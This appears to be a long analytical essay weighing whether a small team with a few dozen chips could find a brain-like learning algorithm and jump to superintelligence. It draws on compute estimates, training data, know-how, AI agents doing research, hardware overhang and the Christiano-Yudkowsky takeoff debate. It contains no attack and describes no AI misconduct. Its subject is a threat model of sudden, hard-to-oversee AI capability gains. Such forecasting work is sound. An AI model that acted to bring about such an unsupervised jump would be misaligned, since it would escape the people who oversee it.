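Even Byrnes's own breakdown leaves a factor of 12.5 from algorithms and code. If the first version of the new method were wasteful by that much, the nine-month run would take more than nine years. Byrnes would say that fast experiments would soon remove the waste. But this second of his two reasons can't support his low compute estimate, because it assumes that a run takes hours or days, which is what he set out to show.

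### If language models get there first

Byrnes's scenario assumes that language models will not reach AGI. In 2025 he wrote that they never would, whatever developers added to them, and that people would find out "quite soon". His test was whether an AI could found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. No language model is publicly known to have done that.

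AI models have come much closer since Byrnes wrote. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at a little over three and a half hours. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest its tasks can measure. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 may be harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view, since he defines general intelligence as the ability to figure out things one doesn't already know. Byrnes has acknowledged some surprise at how much the models can do, but he still expects them to struggle with work unlike anything in their training data.

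This progress makes Byrnes's premise less likely but doesn't refute it. It doesn't directly affect his compute estimate, because an algorithm that needs less compute could exist even if one that needs more reaches AGI first. But the systems running the first algorithm could then search for the more efficient one, and their owners have far more chips to test it on. Byrnes doubts that language models will become that independent as researchers. He also says he isn't sure he cares who or what makes the discovery, but that matters a great deal to a small team hoping to make it first.

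## The data, know-how and staff that the code leaves out

Karpathy's microgpt makes up names because he trained it on a list of names. If he had trained it on a list of English towns, the same 200 lines of code would have made up town names. A system's abilities depend on its training data as well as its algorithm, and somebody has to collect and prepare the data and get the training run to work.

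The fourth premise is that a small team needs no data, know-how or staff that only large developers have. The first objection concerns data. Developers have greatly improved language models by changing the training data while leaving the core algorithm almost unchanged.

### Four ways to improve the data

The simplest method is to remove bad text. Web pages contain a lot of spam, duplicated passages and broken formatting, and training on a useless token takes as much compute as training on a useful one. Developers score documents for quality, often with a small model trained for this, and delete the worst. They also choose how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to keep. If only a quarter of a collection is useful, removing the rest cuts training compute by up to a factor of four.

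Developers also use existing models to write new training text, called synthetic data. A model can produce textbook chapters on a subject that the web covers badly, or thousands of exercises with worked solutions. Microsoft trained its Phi models, which are small for what they can do, largely on such text.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Ordinary text shows the student only which word came next, while a teacher can also supply the probability it gave to every other word. After "She poured the milk into the", the student learns from one example that "jug", "glass" and "bowl" are all likely and that "river" isn't.

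Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer weights, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Only someone who already has BERT can train it with so little compute. Training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

The fourth method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The practice environment is often the expensive part. It consists of the task, the software the model may use and a check that is hard to cheat. For example, an environment for programming might contain a real program with a bug and tests that pass only once the bug is gone.

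Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, used hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks to train its latest model. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the scoring considered both how the model approached a problem and whether its code ran. Building 100,000 such tasks, at one person-day each, would take about 400 person-years. Developers therefore use models to generate many of the tasks, which is cheaper but requires already having a good model.

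### How much "algorithmic progress" is better data

Some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress must be progress in data. At Epoch AI's rough guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. It is hard to attribute that large a gain to algorithms alone when the two models' algorithms look so similar.

Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for the importance of data. He points out that developers used to train on raw web pages and now use heavily processed text, much of it synthetic and aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion, and Epoch AI thinks its competitor Scale AI probably had similar revenue.

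Spending on this scale shows that developers think data matter, but not how much compute the data save. Comparing models directly is more informative. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, and it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this that efficiency improved by a factor of two to five a year. But OpenAI improved both its data and its algorithms over that period, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

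A serious objection to the data explanation is that some studies of efficiency try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. Epoch AI says this is why it isn't fully convinced that better data can account for the numbers.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because developers rarely publish what they trained on and recent web pages contain a lot of model-written text. A study that excludes the known cases of training on such text will miss others, and its results will still include the gains from filtering data. Epoch AI thinks that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both played a large part, and that better data could itself make a model improve faster with scale.

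Distillation can look like algorithmic efficiency, as an example from the study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues shows. Nvidia's Minitron 4B was the smallest model from the main developers to pass a modest score, and it used about 50 times less compute than a Google model had needed. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate it. The compute listed for Minitron covers only about 100 billion tokens, by the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, so it apparently leaves out the training of the larger model.

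A small team can use some of these methods cheaply. Anyone can download large collections of filtered web text, as Karpathy did for his GPT-2 run, or use a model with public weights as a teacher. These resources make it easier to build a good small model. They help less with overtaking frontier models, because a student mostly learns what its teacher can already do, and a large company can use its own unreleased models as teachers.

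Byrnes would say that none of this applies to a brain-like algorithm, because its abilities wouldn't depend on training data in the same way. People become programmers without hundreds of thousands of automatically scored exercises. A system that learned as they do would still have to study medicine or law before practising it, but the books are easy to get, and it could learn the rest on the job. If Byrnes is right, data would be a small obstacle, but if the new algorithm learns more like a language model, the team will need the same expensive data as everyone else.

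### Know-how and the 41-fold spread

A developer also needs tacit knowledge, which is in neither its code nor its data. This is what practitioners can do but have not written down. In AI, it includes noticing early that a training run is going wrong, guessing which of several faults is the cause, and knowing which small experiments to trust. Nobody has a way to measure it directly.

Mertens and colleagues provide indirect evidence. After adjusting for each developer's average, they found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from ten main developers.

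By their equation, if the less efficient model scored 50%, the more efficient one would score 78% with the same compute. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold.

Two models that one company releases within a few months of each other presumably share much of their code. If the code determined how good a model is, the two should get similar results from similar compute. The spread in their results therefore suggests that a lot depends on how people do the work, including how they choose the data and tune the run.

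But the 41-fold figure measures everything that the regression leaves unexplained, and skill is only one possible cause. A company may have specialised a model for programming and accepted worse results on academic questions. The wider gap in mathematics fits this explanation, since Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers trained specifically for mathematics. Companies also change their algorithms between models without telling anyone.

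Errors in the compute figures would also widen the spread. For example, the study's apparent overcount for DeepSeek-V3 would make that model look 18 times less efficient than it was. For many models that developers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular use, the study used the token count of the original model. Any gain from the extra training then appears to have used no compute, although the choice of count hardly changed the results for models where both were available.

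The spread also counts against the idea that know-how belongs to a company. All ten developers are experienced, and a developer that had mastered training should get consistent results. Mertens and colleagues mention the general uncertainty of training as a possible reason why their results vary. Luck would also be a problem for a small team, because a team that can afford only one run can't pick the best of several.

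Even part of the spread would slow such a team considerably. The earlier estimate of a human lifetime's compute implied a nine-month run. If the team's execution were worse than that estimate assumes by the full factor of 41, the run would take 31 years. If execution explained only half of the spread on a logarithmic scale, the factor would be 6.4, and the run would take almost five years.

Meta's recent experience is further evidence that chips and published papers aren't enough. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) reports that Meta has spent billions of dollars since 2025 on new leadership, data centres and star researchers with multimillion-dollar salaries to keep pace with its rivals. In October 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta had caught up. He credited a large amount of compute and "a lot of very rigorous scientific work".

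Meta could already read everything its competitors had published, so it must have expected the researchers to bring something more. That might be tacit knowledge, but it might also be new ideas or unpublished recipes that they could have written down. Meta also bought so many chips over the same period that nobody can tell from its progress how much the researchers contributed.

Know-how is in one respect less of a barrier for a small team than compute, because a few people can take it with them when they leave a company. A team of ten who had all trained frontier models would start with much of what they needed to train another.

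If the algorithm were one that nobody had used before, experts on language models might have no special skill at training it, so the large companies would lose part of their advantage. The discoverers would be the first to learn how to train it, but they would learn through failed runs, which they could afford only if each run were cheap.

### Small staff with billions of dollars

Researchers have been leaving the large companies to start their own laboratories. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 such "neolabs" founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, an average of almost $800 million each. Under 35% had released anything commercial.

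Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the closest of these to Yudkowsky's team in the basement, apart from its funding. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* says that SSI had about 20 employees when it raised the $2 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than 1,000. Sutskever had told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb".

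Sutskever has said little about what the mountain is, but he and Byrnes may be pursuing similar ideas. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* quotes him as saying that SSI works on overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions. He also argues that AI has left an "age of scaling", when more data and chips were enough, and entered an "age of research" that depends on new ideas.

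By August 2026, SSI had more than 50 employees and had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Singh puts the amount raised at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. Even the lower figure works out to up to $140 million per employee. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $7 billion would rent about 400,000 H100s for a year.

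SSI plans to spend much of this money on chips. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling up, and *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (Exame, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested after getting a rare look at that research.

Outsiders can't judge whether Nvidia was right. When it invested, SSI had existed for two years without releasing a product or giving a public demonstration. Globes reported a month later that a first model might be on the way, but the claims about what it could do were rumours.

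SSI is too young to show whether a small staff can overtake the large companies, so its plans are more informative than its results. Sutskever believes ideas now matter more than scale and employs few people, yet he still wants much more compute. He may simply be taking money that investors were eager to give him. But he would have had little reason to seek ten times the compute if he thought his idea would reach superintelligence on a few dozen chips.

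Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion in July 2025, has published more. It announced its second-generation model, Inkling 2 Small, in November 2026 and says the model scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index at the end of September.

That is a respectable result for a company less than two years old, and the "Small" in the name suggests that a larger model may follow. Thinking Machines attributes the improvement over its earlier model to more efficient pretraining and one large run of reinforcement learning, and doesn't claim a new core algorithm. Its progress shows that a new company with enough money can learn to train a capable model fairly quickly. This is some evidence that know-how spreads, but very little evidence about what a team with 32 chips could do.

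### AI agents as research staff

A small team might not need to hire anybody if AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could do the work. The best public figures on how far this has gone come from an index Anthropic published in September 2026, which measures how much of the company's own AI research and development its model Claude performs.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale Epoch AI designed. It runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI does all the work. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

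Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead gives the earlier figure as about 1% in March. AI was at level 3 or above for more than 90% of the work and at level 5 for none of it. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

Anthropic based the index on internal messages and documents, and says it used its own models to do the rating. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an interest in impressive numbers. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes.

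A simple formula called Amdahl's law shows why those can differ. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the project would be only 1.35 times faster with *p* at 26%, and ten times faster with *p* at 90%. The formula understates Anthropic's gain in one way, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work. But it explains a problem the company already has. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there because people now have to check so much AI-written code.

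AI agents have become very good at some parts of research. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, describes a test in which an AI is given the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. In that test, somebody else has already chosen the question and found a method that works.

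At Anthropic, people still supervise even the work that Claude leads. Agents like Claude could do much of the engineering for a small team, which suits a team with one very good idea and few people, but someone on the team would still have to choose the questions and decide which results to believe.

This could change soon. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects that within a year or two AI will start automating AI research and capabilities will improve much faster. In its amended share prospectus, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies can be sued for leaving risks out of a prospectus, so this statement is more a warning than a forecast.

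### What the agents run on

Agents need compute both to think and to run their experiments. Suppose the small team uses a model like DeepSeek-V4's flagship, which has 49 billion active weights. Generating one token takes about two operations per active weight, or about 10^11 FLOP. If the team's 32 H100s ran at 10% of their peak speed, which allows for the inefficiency of generating text, they could generate about 32,000 tokens a second. That is enough for roughly 650 agents at 50 tokens a second each, provided the chips' memory could support that many.

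A staff of 650 agents would relieve a few dozen people's shortage of staff but create a shortage of compute, because it would leave no chips for experiments. If the team gave half its chips to experiments, 20 agents would share each experimental chip, and an agent that needed a chip for one hour would wait most of a day for its turn.

The same problem affects any feedback loop in which AI improves the software that runs AI. Researchers measure the returns to research in such a loop by how much the software's efficiency rises when research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Epoch AI says that estimates of these returns fall on both sides of that threshold and are very uncertain.

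These estimates also ignore improvements that help only in larger training runs. A group that couldn't enlarge its runs would gain less from the loop, though Epoch AI thinks automated researchers might find ways around this. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are already about 46 times as many as the 650 a small team could run, and Anthropic has far more chips for testing their proposals.

The best counterargument is that the small team can rent agents instead of running them itself, which leaves all 32 chips for experiments. In late September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the price of its flagship. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* describes this as part of a price war with Anthropic. The cheaper model is less capable, but many engineering tasks don't need the best one.

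Models with public weights are also close behind. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for AI, found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026. If that refers to ratings on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two answers, the gap is about 50 points. People would prefer the closed model in about 57% of comparisons. (Votes on chatbot answers may say little about which model is the better researcher.)

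Renting would help most in the scenario Byrnes describes, where 32 chips are plenty for experiments. Anthropic has imagined companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the same ratio, a team of 30 would do the work of 3,000 to 30,000. Large companies could rent the same help, so it would improve the team's chances of building the system more than its chances of staying ahead.

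If a team with a secret algorithm rented agents to work on it, the code would pass through the computers of a provider that could use the algorithm on a far larger scale. A contract might forbid that, but the team's whole lead would then depend on the provider honoring it. The team could keep the code private by running an open model on its own hardware, but this would leave fewer chips for experiments.

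## Whether capability would arrive in one jump

A team could find the algorithm and pay for the training without causing a sudden jump. Its first systems might be weak, and later ones might improve gradually and in public view. The fifth premise, that capability jumps when the algorithm first works, rules this out.

### Why a worse version usually comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known argument against a jump. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a superintelligence would still be extremely useful, so it would attract money and researchers, who would make the easy improvements long before anyone reached the final version.

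Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3%.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay point by point in a published 2021 exchange with Christiano. He accepted that there is always an earlier, worse version, but denied that it must have nearly as much effect. He argued that a system with 95% of the necessary technology might have less than 10% of the impact. As an example, he asked which digital currency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas, came out a year earlier and carried a tenth of the transactions.

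They also disagreed about the comparison between chimpanzees and people. Christiano attributed the gap to the fact that evolution never selected chimps for usefulness. He argued that features nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly, but AI developers try to improve usefulness directly. Yudkowsky answered that the comparison still shows how much capability a small change in design can add.

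Language models have so far developed more as Christiano expected. They make many mistakes, yet customers pay for them and investors have put enormous sums into better ones. Ryan Greenblatt counts this investment as roughly two-to-one evidence for gradual over sudden progress. By that ratio, someone who had given a sudden takeoff a 90% chance would lower it to about 82%, and someone who had given it 20% would lower it to about 11%.

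Christiano's argument is weaker for an unfashionable method that nobody sells. If language models can do everything its first versions do, and do it better, the method won't attract the investment that Christiano expects to use up the easy gains.

### Byrnes's missing bottleneck

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that getting from a new method's first impressive results to ASI would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, which a team of fifteen could complete within two years.

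Byrnes considers an objection in Christiano's style. An AI can be faster than a person, have a larger network and exist in many copies. Developers could use these advantages early to make up for its weaknesses, so no big gain would remain once the system reached human level. Byrnes answers that gradual progress would require an obstacle that let the method do impressive work but kept it from ASI through hundreds of person-years of experiments. "And I'm just not seeing what that could be," he writes. If researchers did get stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of how the brain works.

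He restates the point with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving the system.

People who expect language models to reach superintelligence quickly usually think improvement will get harder but expect AIs doing research to increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy, so a small team could improve its system quickly without the AI's help.

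Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so the fact that Byrnes can't think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that none exists. Training time could be one. Byrnes expects a full run to take a couple of weeks, which would allow about 50 consecutive runs in two years. If a run instead takes nine months, as the earlier estimate of a lifetime's computation implies, the team could finish only two in that time. Memory could be another bottleneck, because the first systems that learn continually might forget a lot or learn the wrong lessons.

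Byrnes would probably say that a system with such faults isn't yet impressive, so his two years haven't started. He starts counting only when the method does intellectual work that language models can't, and he agrees that getting that far will take a lot of effort. The better language models become, the later he starts counting, so some of the suddenness comes from his choice of starting point. The team might see steady progress for years while outsiders, who compare its system with the best language model, see nothing of interest until the end.

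That would still surprise the world, but the jump in what AI can do would be smaller than a jump from "unimpressive", because the new system would be overtaking an already very capable language model.

### Testing the AlphaZero analogy

Byrnes compares his algorithm to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. He thinks existing human knowledge limits how far a language model can get by imitation, but AlphaZero didn't learn by imitating people. He says it took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to go far beyond it.

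AlphaZero did pass through the human range quickly. After four hours of training it overtook Stockfish, a chess program that was already much stronger than any person. But DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the practice games. Their combined peak speed with 8-bit numbers was equal to that of about 230 H100s, seven times as many as the small team has.

The analogy also assumes that a system can keep learning from practice after it passes human level, as it can in a board game. A system learning medicine can read what people already know, but to learn more it has to run experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make patients recover sooner. Byrnes can reply that human scientists also made progress without a superhuman teacher. But that progress took many people and several centuries, and fast copies of an AI would shorten the thinking more than the experiments.

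AlphaZero's predecessors offer a more direct test, because people had recorded the strength of Go programs for decades. In another conversation from 2021, between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano put earlier progress at about 200 Elo points a year (Elo is a rating based on wins and losses). DeepMind's best system of 2017 was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. By AI Impacts' formula, the jump was

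3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years.

Christiano subtracted at least two years for faster hardware during play and some more for inflated ratings, but he still estimated that DeepMind's Go program was about ten years ahead of schedule. That is just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity. He thought this happened because few people had tried hard to build a Go program, and DeepMind then used far more engineering effort and compute than any earlier project.

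AI did run well ahead of its trend in Go, and Christiano says that if AI improved itself the way AlphaZero improved at Go, "it would happen extremely fast". But the jump came from a well-funded company, whose program overtook others that were already difficult opponents for strong amateurs.

### Chips waiting for an algorithm

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) offers a different reason to expect a jump. It examines the argument that cheap hardware will soon lead to human-level AI. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) explains how the outcome depends on what limits AI progress.

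If the software is easy and researchers are waiting for faster chips, the first human-level AI will need about as much hardware as anyone can afford, and its owners can run more copies only as fast as they get more chips. If the chips are already good enough but nobody has the right idea, the chips will keep improving in the meantime, and whoever finds the idea can run many copies of the AI at once, or faster and larger ones. Sandberg calls this spare capacity a hardware overhang, and concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for an AI transition that is both late and smooth.

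A long delay matters a good deal. If the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, the rate Barnett uses, the same budget buys 14 times as much after ten years and 190 times as much after twenty.

When chips are scarce, the overhang is larger than the argument implies, because training a model takes much more computation than running it. DeepSeek's cluster spent 57 days training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the cluster could have generated about three times as many tokens in that time. Even at a quarter of that rate, it could have run about 45,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second. So the owner of a newly trained model can immediately run many copies of it, even if training used all the owner's chips.

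A small team would get much less. If 32 chips need nine months to do the computation of a 20-year childhood, they can then run about 27 adult minds at human speed. A company with 100,000 of the same chips could run about 83,000. Byrnes expects that the chips in existence could run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, but almost all of those chips will belong to others.

Investment in language models may make a later jump sharper. Christiano expects this investment to use up the easy gains, but it also pays for data centres full of chips that a different algorithm could use. The sharpness of the jump would depend on how efficient the first working version was. If that version needed a thousand times more compute than a mature one, as Greenblatt thinks possible, it would use up much of this hardware overhang and the jump would be less sharp.

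### Jumps in 38 technological trends

There is some historical evidence on how often technologies jump. AI Impacts collected inventions that looked like sudden breakthroughs and found data on 38 trends in about 21 areas. Its researchers measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend each advance came, and judged whether that trend was clear enough for the advance to count as a definite break, which they call a robust discontinuity.

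Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump worth ten years of earlier progress, and 15 had one worth a century. Many of these jumps were in sparse or noisy data, and only ten events caused a jump that was both robust and worth more than a century. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of these ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Likely reason |
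|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of rapid pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer wanted a giant ship |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electricity replaced ships |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A new cable after the first one failed |
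| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | The German army gave up accuracy for range |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft finally had enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | A new source of energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | A missile with that range has to be very fast |
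| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

The discovery of the superconductor is probably the closest match to the small-team scenario, since it was made in university laboratories. Most of the others were big engineering projects, and several did little good. The *Great Eastern*, for example, lost money as a passenger ship.

Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to its purpose or value. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. General intelligence is closer to overall performance than to a single feature, which is some reason to expect smoother progress.

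Steady progress can produce a jump, as it did in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aircraft didn't have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record rose all at once after sixteen years of gradual improvement in aircraft.

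A new learning algorithm could improve in the same way, unnoticed, until it could do whole jobs. But somebody who tracked its progress could see this coming. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets get faster could have predicted the jump from intercontinental missiles. To catch people unprepared, Byrnes's algorithm would have to improve where few people were looking, or become able to do whole jobs too quickly for them to react.

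In the trends AI Impacts studied, large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of progress on average. This figure roughly indicates how likely any given level of capability is to arrive in such a jump. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump, so the figure for ordinary technologies is probably lower. Neither chess nor image recognition had a jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate, though for image recognition the researchers could compare AlexNet with only two years of earlier contests.

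### Nuclear weapons as the hard case

Nuclear weapons are the strongest example of a compact idea that caused a jump in capability. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Let *k* be the average number of these that split another nucleus. One split leads to an average of *k*^*n* splits *n* rounds later. If *k* is 0.99, the reaction dies out after about 100 splits in total. If *k* is 2, the reaction splits a kilogram of uranium in about 80 rounds, which take less than a millionth of a second.

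A piece of uranium slightly too small for a bomb doesn't make a slightly weaker bomb. Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to make this point against Christiano. An hour before the reactor started working, the pile of uranium was close to working but produced hardly any power.

Grace reports that over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. A physicist can explain the chain reaction in a paragraph, but the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, most of it for plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. The bomb therefore supports the fifth premise, but it counts against assuming that a project will be cheap because the idea behind it is short.

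Christiano calls nuclear weapons the outer limit of what seems plausible for AI. He notes that the country that built them accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

In a later discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to using the cost of past technologies as a guide to AGI. Physics determined that a nuclear bomb needs rare materials and huge factories. If it had needed only common materials and an obscure idea, a lone researcher might have built one. He argued that facts about intelligence will likewise determine what AGI needs, and that people can learn almost nothing about those facts from the history of steam engines.

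Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought history should count for more. If one technology in 20 had an effect like that of nuclear weapons, he would start at about 5% for the next one and move only for a specific reason. Nuclear weapons had such a reason, because they used new physics. He saw no comparable difference between a human brain and an artificial neural network. (The 5% was an illustration rather than a measured rate.)

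The disagreement is about whether learning has anything like a critical mass. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two possible causes of a jump in a technology: either few people are working on it, or it does nothing useful until every part is in place. Byrnes can't easily rely on the first, since he says researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the brain's algorithm. His argument for a jump therefore depends on the algorithm being of no use until the last part is found.

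So far, learning algorithms have mostly not had a threshold like uranium's critical mass, where a small addition causes a sudden change. A somewhat smaller network usually performs somewhat worse, and animals with less cortex than people can still learn. One missing vital part could explain the poor results of brain simulations, but so could many missing parts.

Software can sometimes produce a jump in capability without new factories. One reader of Christiano's essay suggested looking for algorithms whose computation grew much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier methods. Christiano knew of no such algorithm with a large economic effect, and said that even one would make him more sympathetic to the idea of a sudden takeoff.

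The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, is a good candidate for a short program that produced a sudden jump in capability. It finds the frequencies in a signal of *n* measurements in about *n* log₂ *n* steps, where the direct method takes about *n*². It is roughly 100 times faster for 1,000 measurements and 50,000 times faster for a million. The code fits on a page, and much of digital signal processing came to depend on it. But it sped up only one well-defined calculation, and engineers still had to build the products that used it.

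### Steps in the AI record

The closest thing to a record of general AI capability is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The method behind it gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Epoch AI estimates that frontier capability has recently risen by about 15 points a year. The largest steps from one record to the next were about six points each, or about five months of progress at that rate, and came around OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 in late 2024.

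Those two were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which needed a new training method. Even that method didn't produce a jump anywhere near two years of progress. According to Epoch AI, progress had been about half as fast before April 2024, and at the earlier rate six points would have taken about nine months. That acceleration fits a pattern in Grace's data. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

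Scores on single benchmarks have risen much more abruptly. When ARC Prize released the exploration games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Yet between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score on the Capabilities Index rose from 150 to 167, close to its usual pace.

The formula explains most of the difference. While a model's ability is far below a benchmark's difficulty, its score stays near zero even when the model improves a lot. Once its ability is close to the difficulty, a modest gain raises the score a lot.

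Long tasks make the effect stronger. Suppose a game takes 100 correct moves in a row. A player who gets each move right 94.8% of the time wins about 0.5% of games, while one who gets each move right 99.5% of the time wins about 61%, even though the second player's error rate per move is only about ten times lower. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't score games in exactly this way. Developers may also work harder on a new test once it is public.

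A jump on one benchmark can still matter in practice. An employer can't hand over a job to an AI that fails halfway through, so usefulness may rise as abruptly as the score on a long task. The index can also hide a sudden gain in one important ability by averaging it with many others. All the leading models on it are related, so its smoothness is weak evidence about an algorithm that works differently.

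### Greenblatt's probabilities

In 2025, Greenblatt replied to Byrnes that he saw about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s would build a system that goes from unimpressive to ASI in under two weeks, before any larger, better-resourced group created powerful AI. He assumed that other developers weren't deliberately holding back for a long period, for instance because of regulation.

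Greenblatt's 3% covers only part of Byrnes's scenario, which allows up to two years. A team that took six months would fit Byrnes's scenario but wouldn't count toward Greenblatt's 3%. Greenblatt said the figure wasn't very stable and that he would go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree with him.

He thought a large algorithmic jump was more likely in general. Such a jump would equal at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which counts both hardware and algorithmic gains. He gave it about a 10% chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extremely capable ASI. Two years of progress would be 30 points on Epoch AI's index, five times the largest steps so far.

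The effect of such a jump would also depend on how much ability each increase in compute adds. Greenblatt estimates that ten times more effective compute currently improves language models by about one standard deviation of human performance. He can imagine the gain rising to between four and six standard deviations for AGI, partly because he thinks making a human brain ten times larger might add about four. A 400-fold jump would be worth 2.6 standard deviations at the current rate and more than ten at a rate of four. An average person and an outstanding one differ by about three or four standard deviations, so at the higher rate AI could pass through most of the human range at once.

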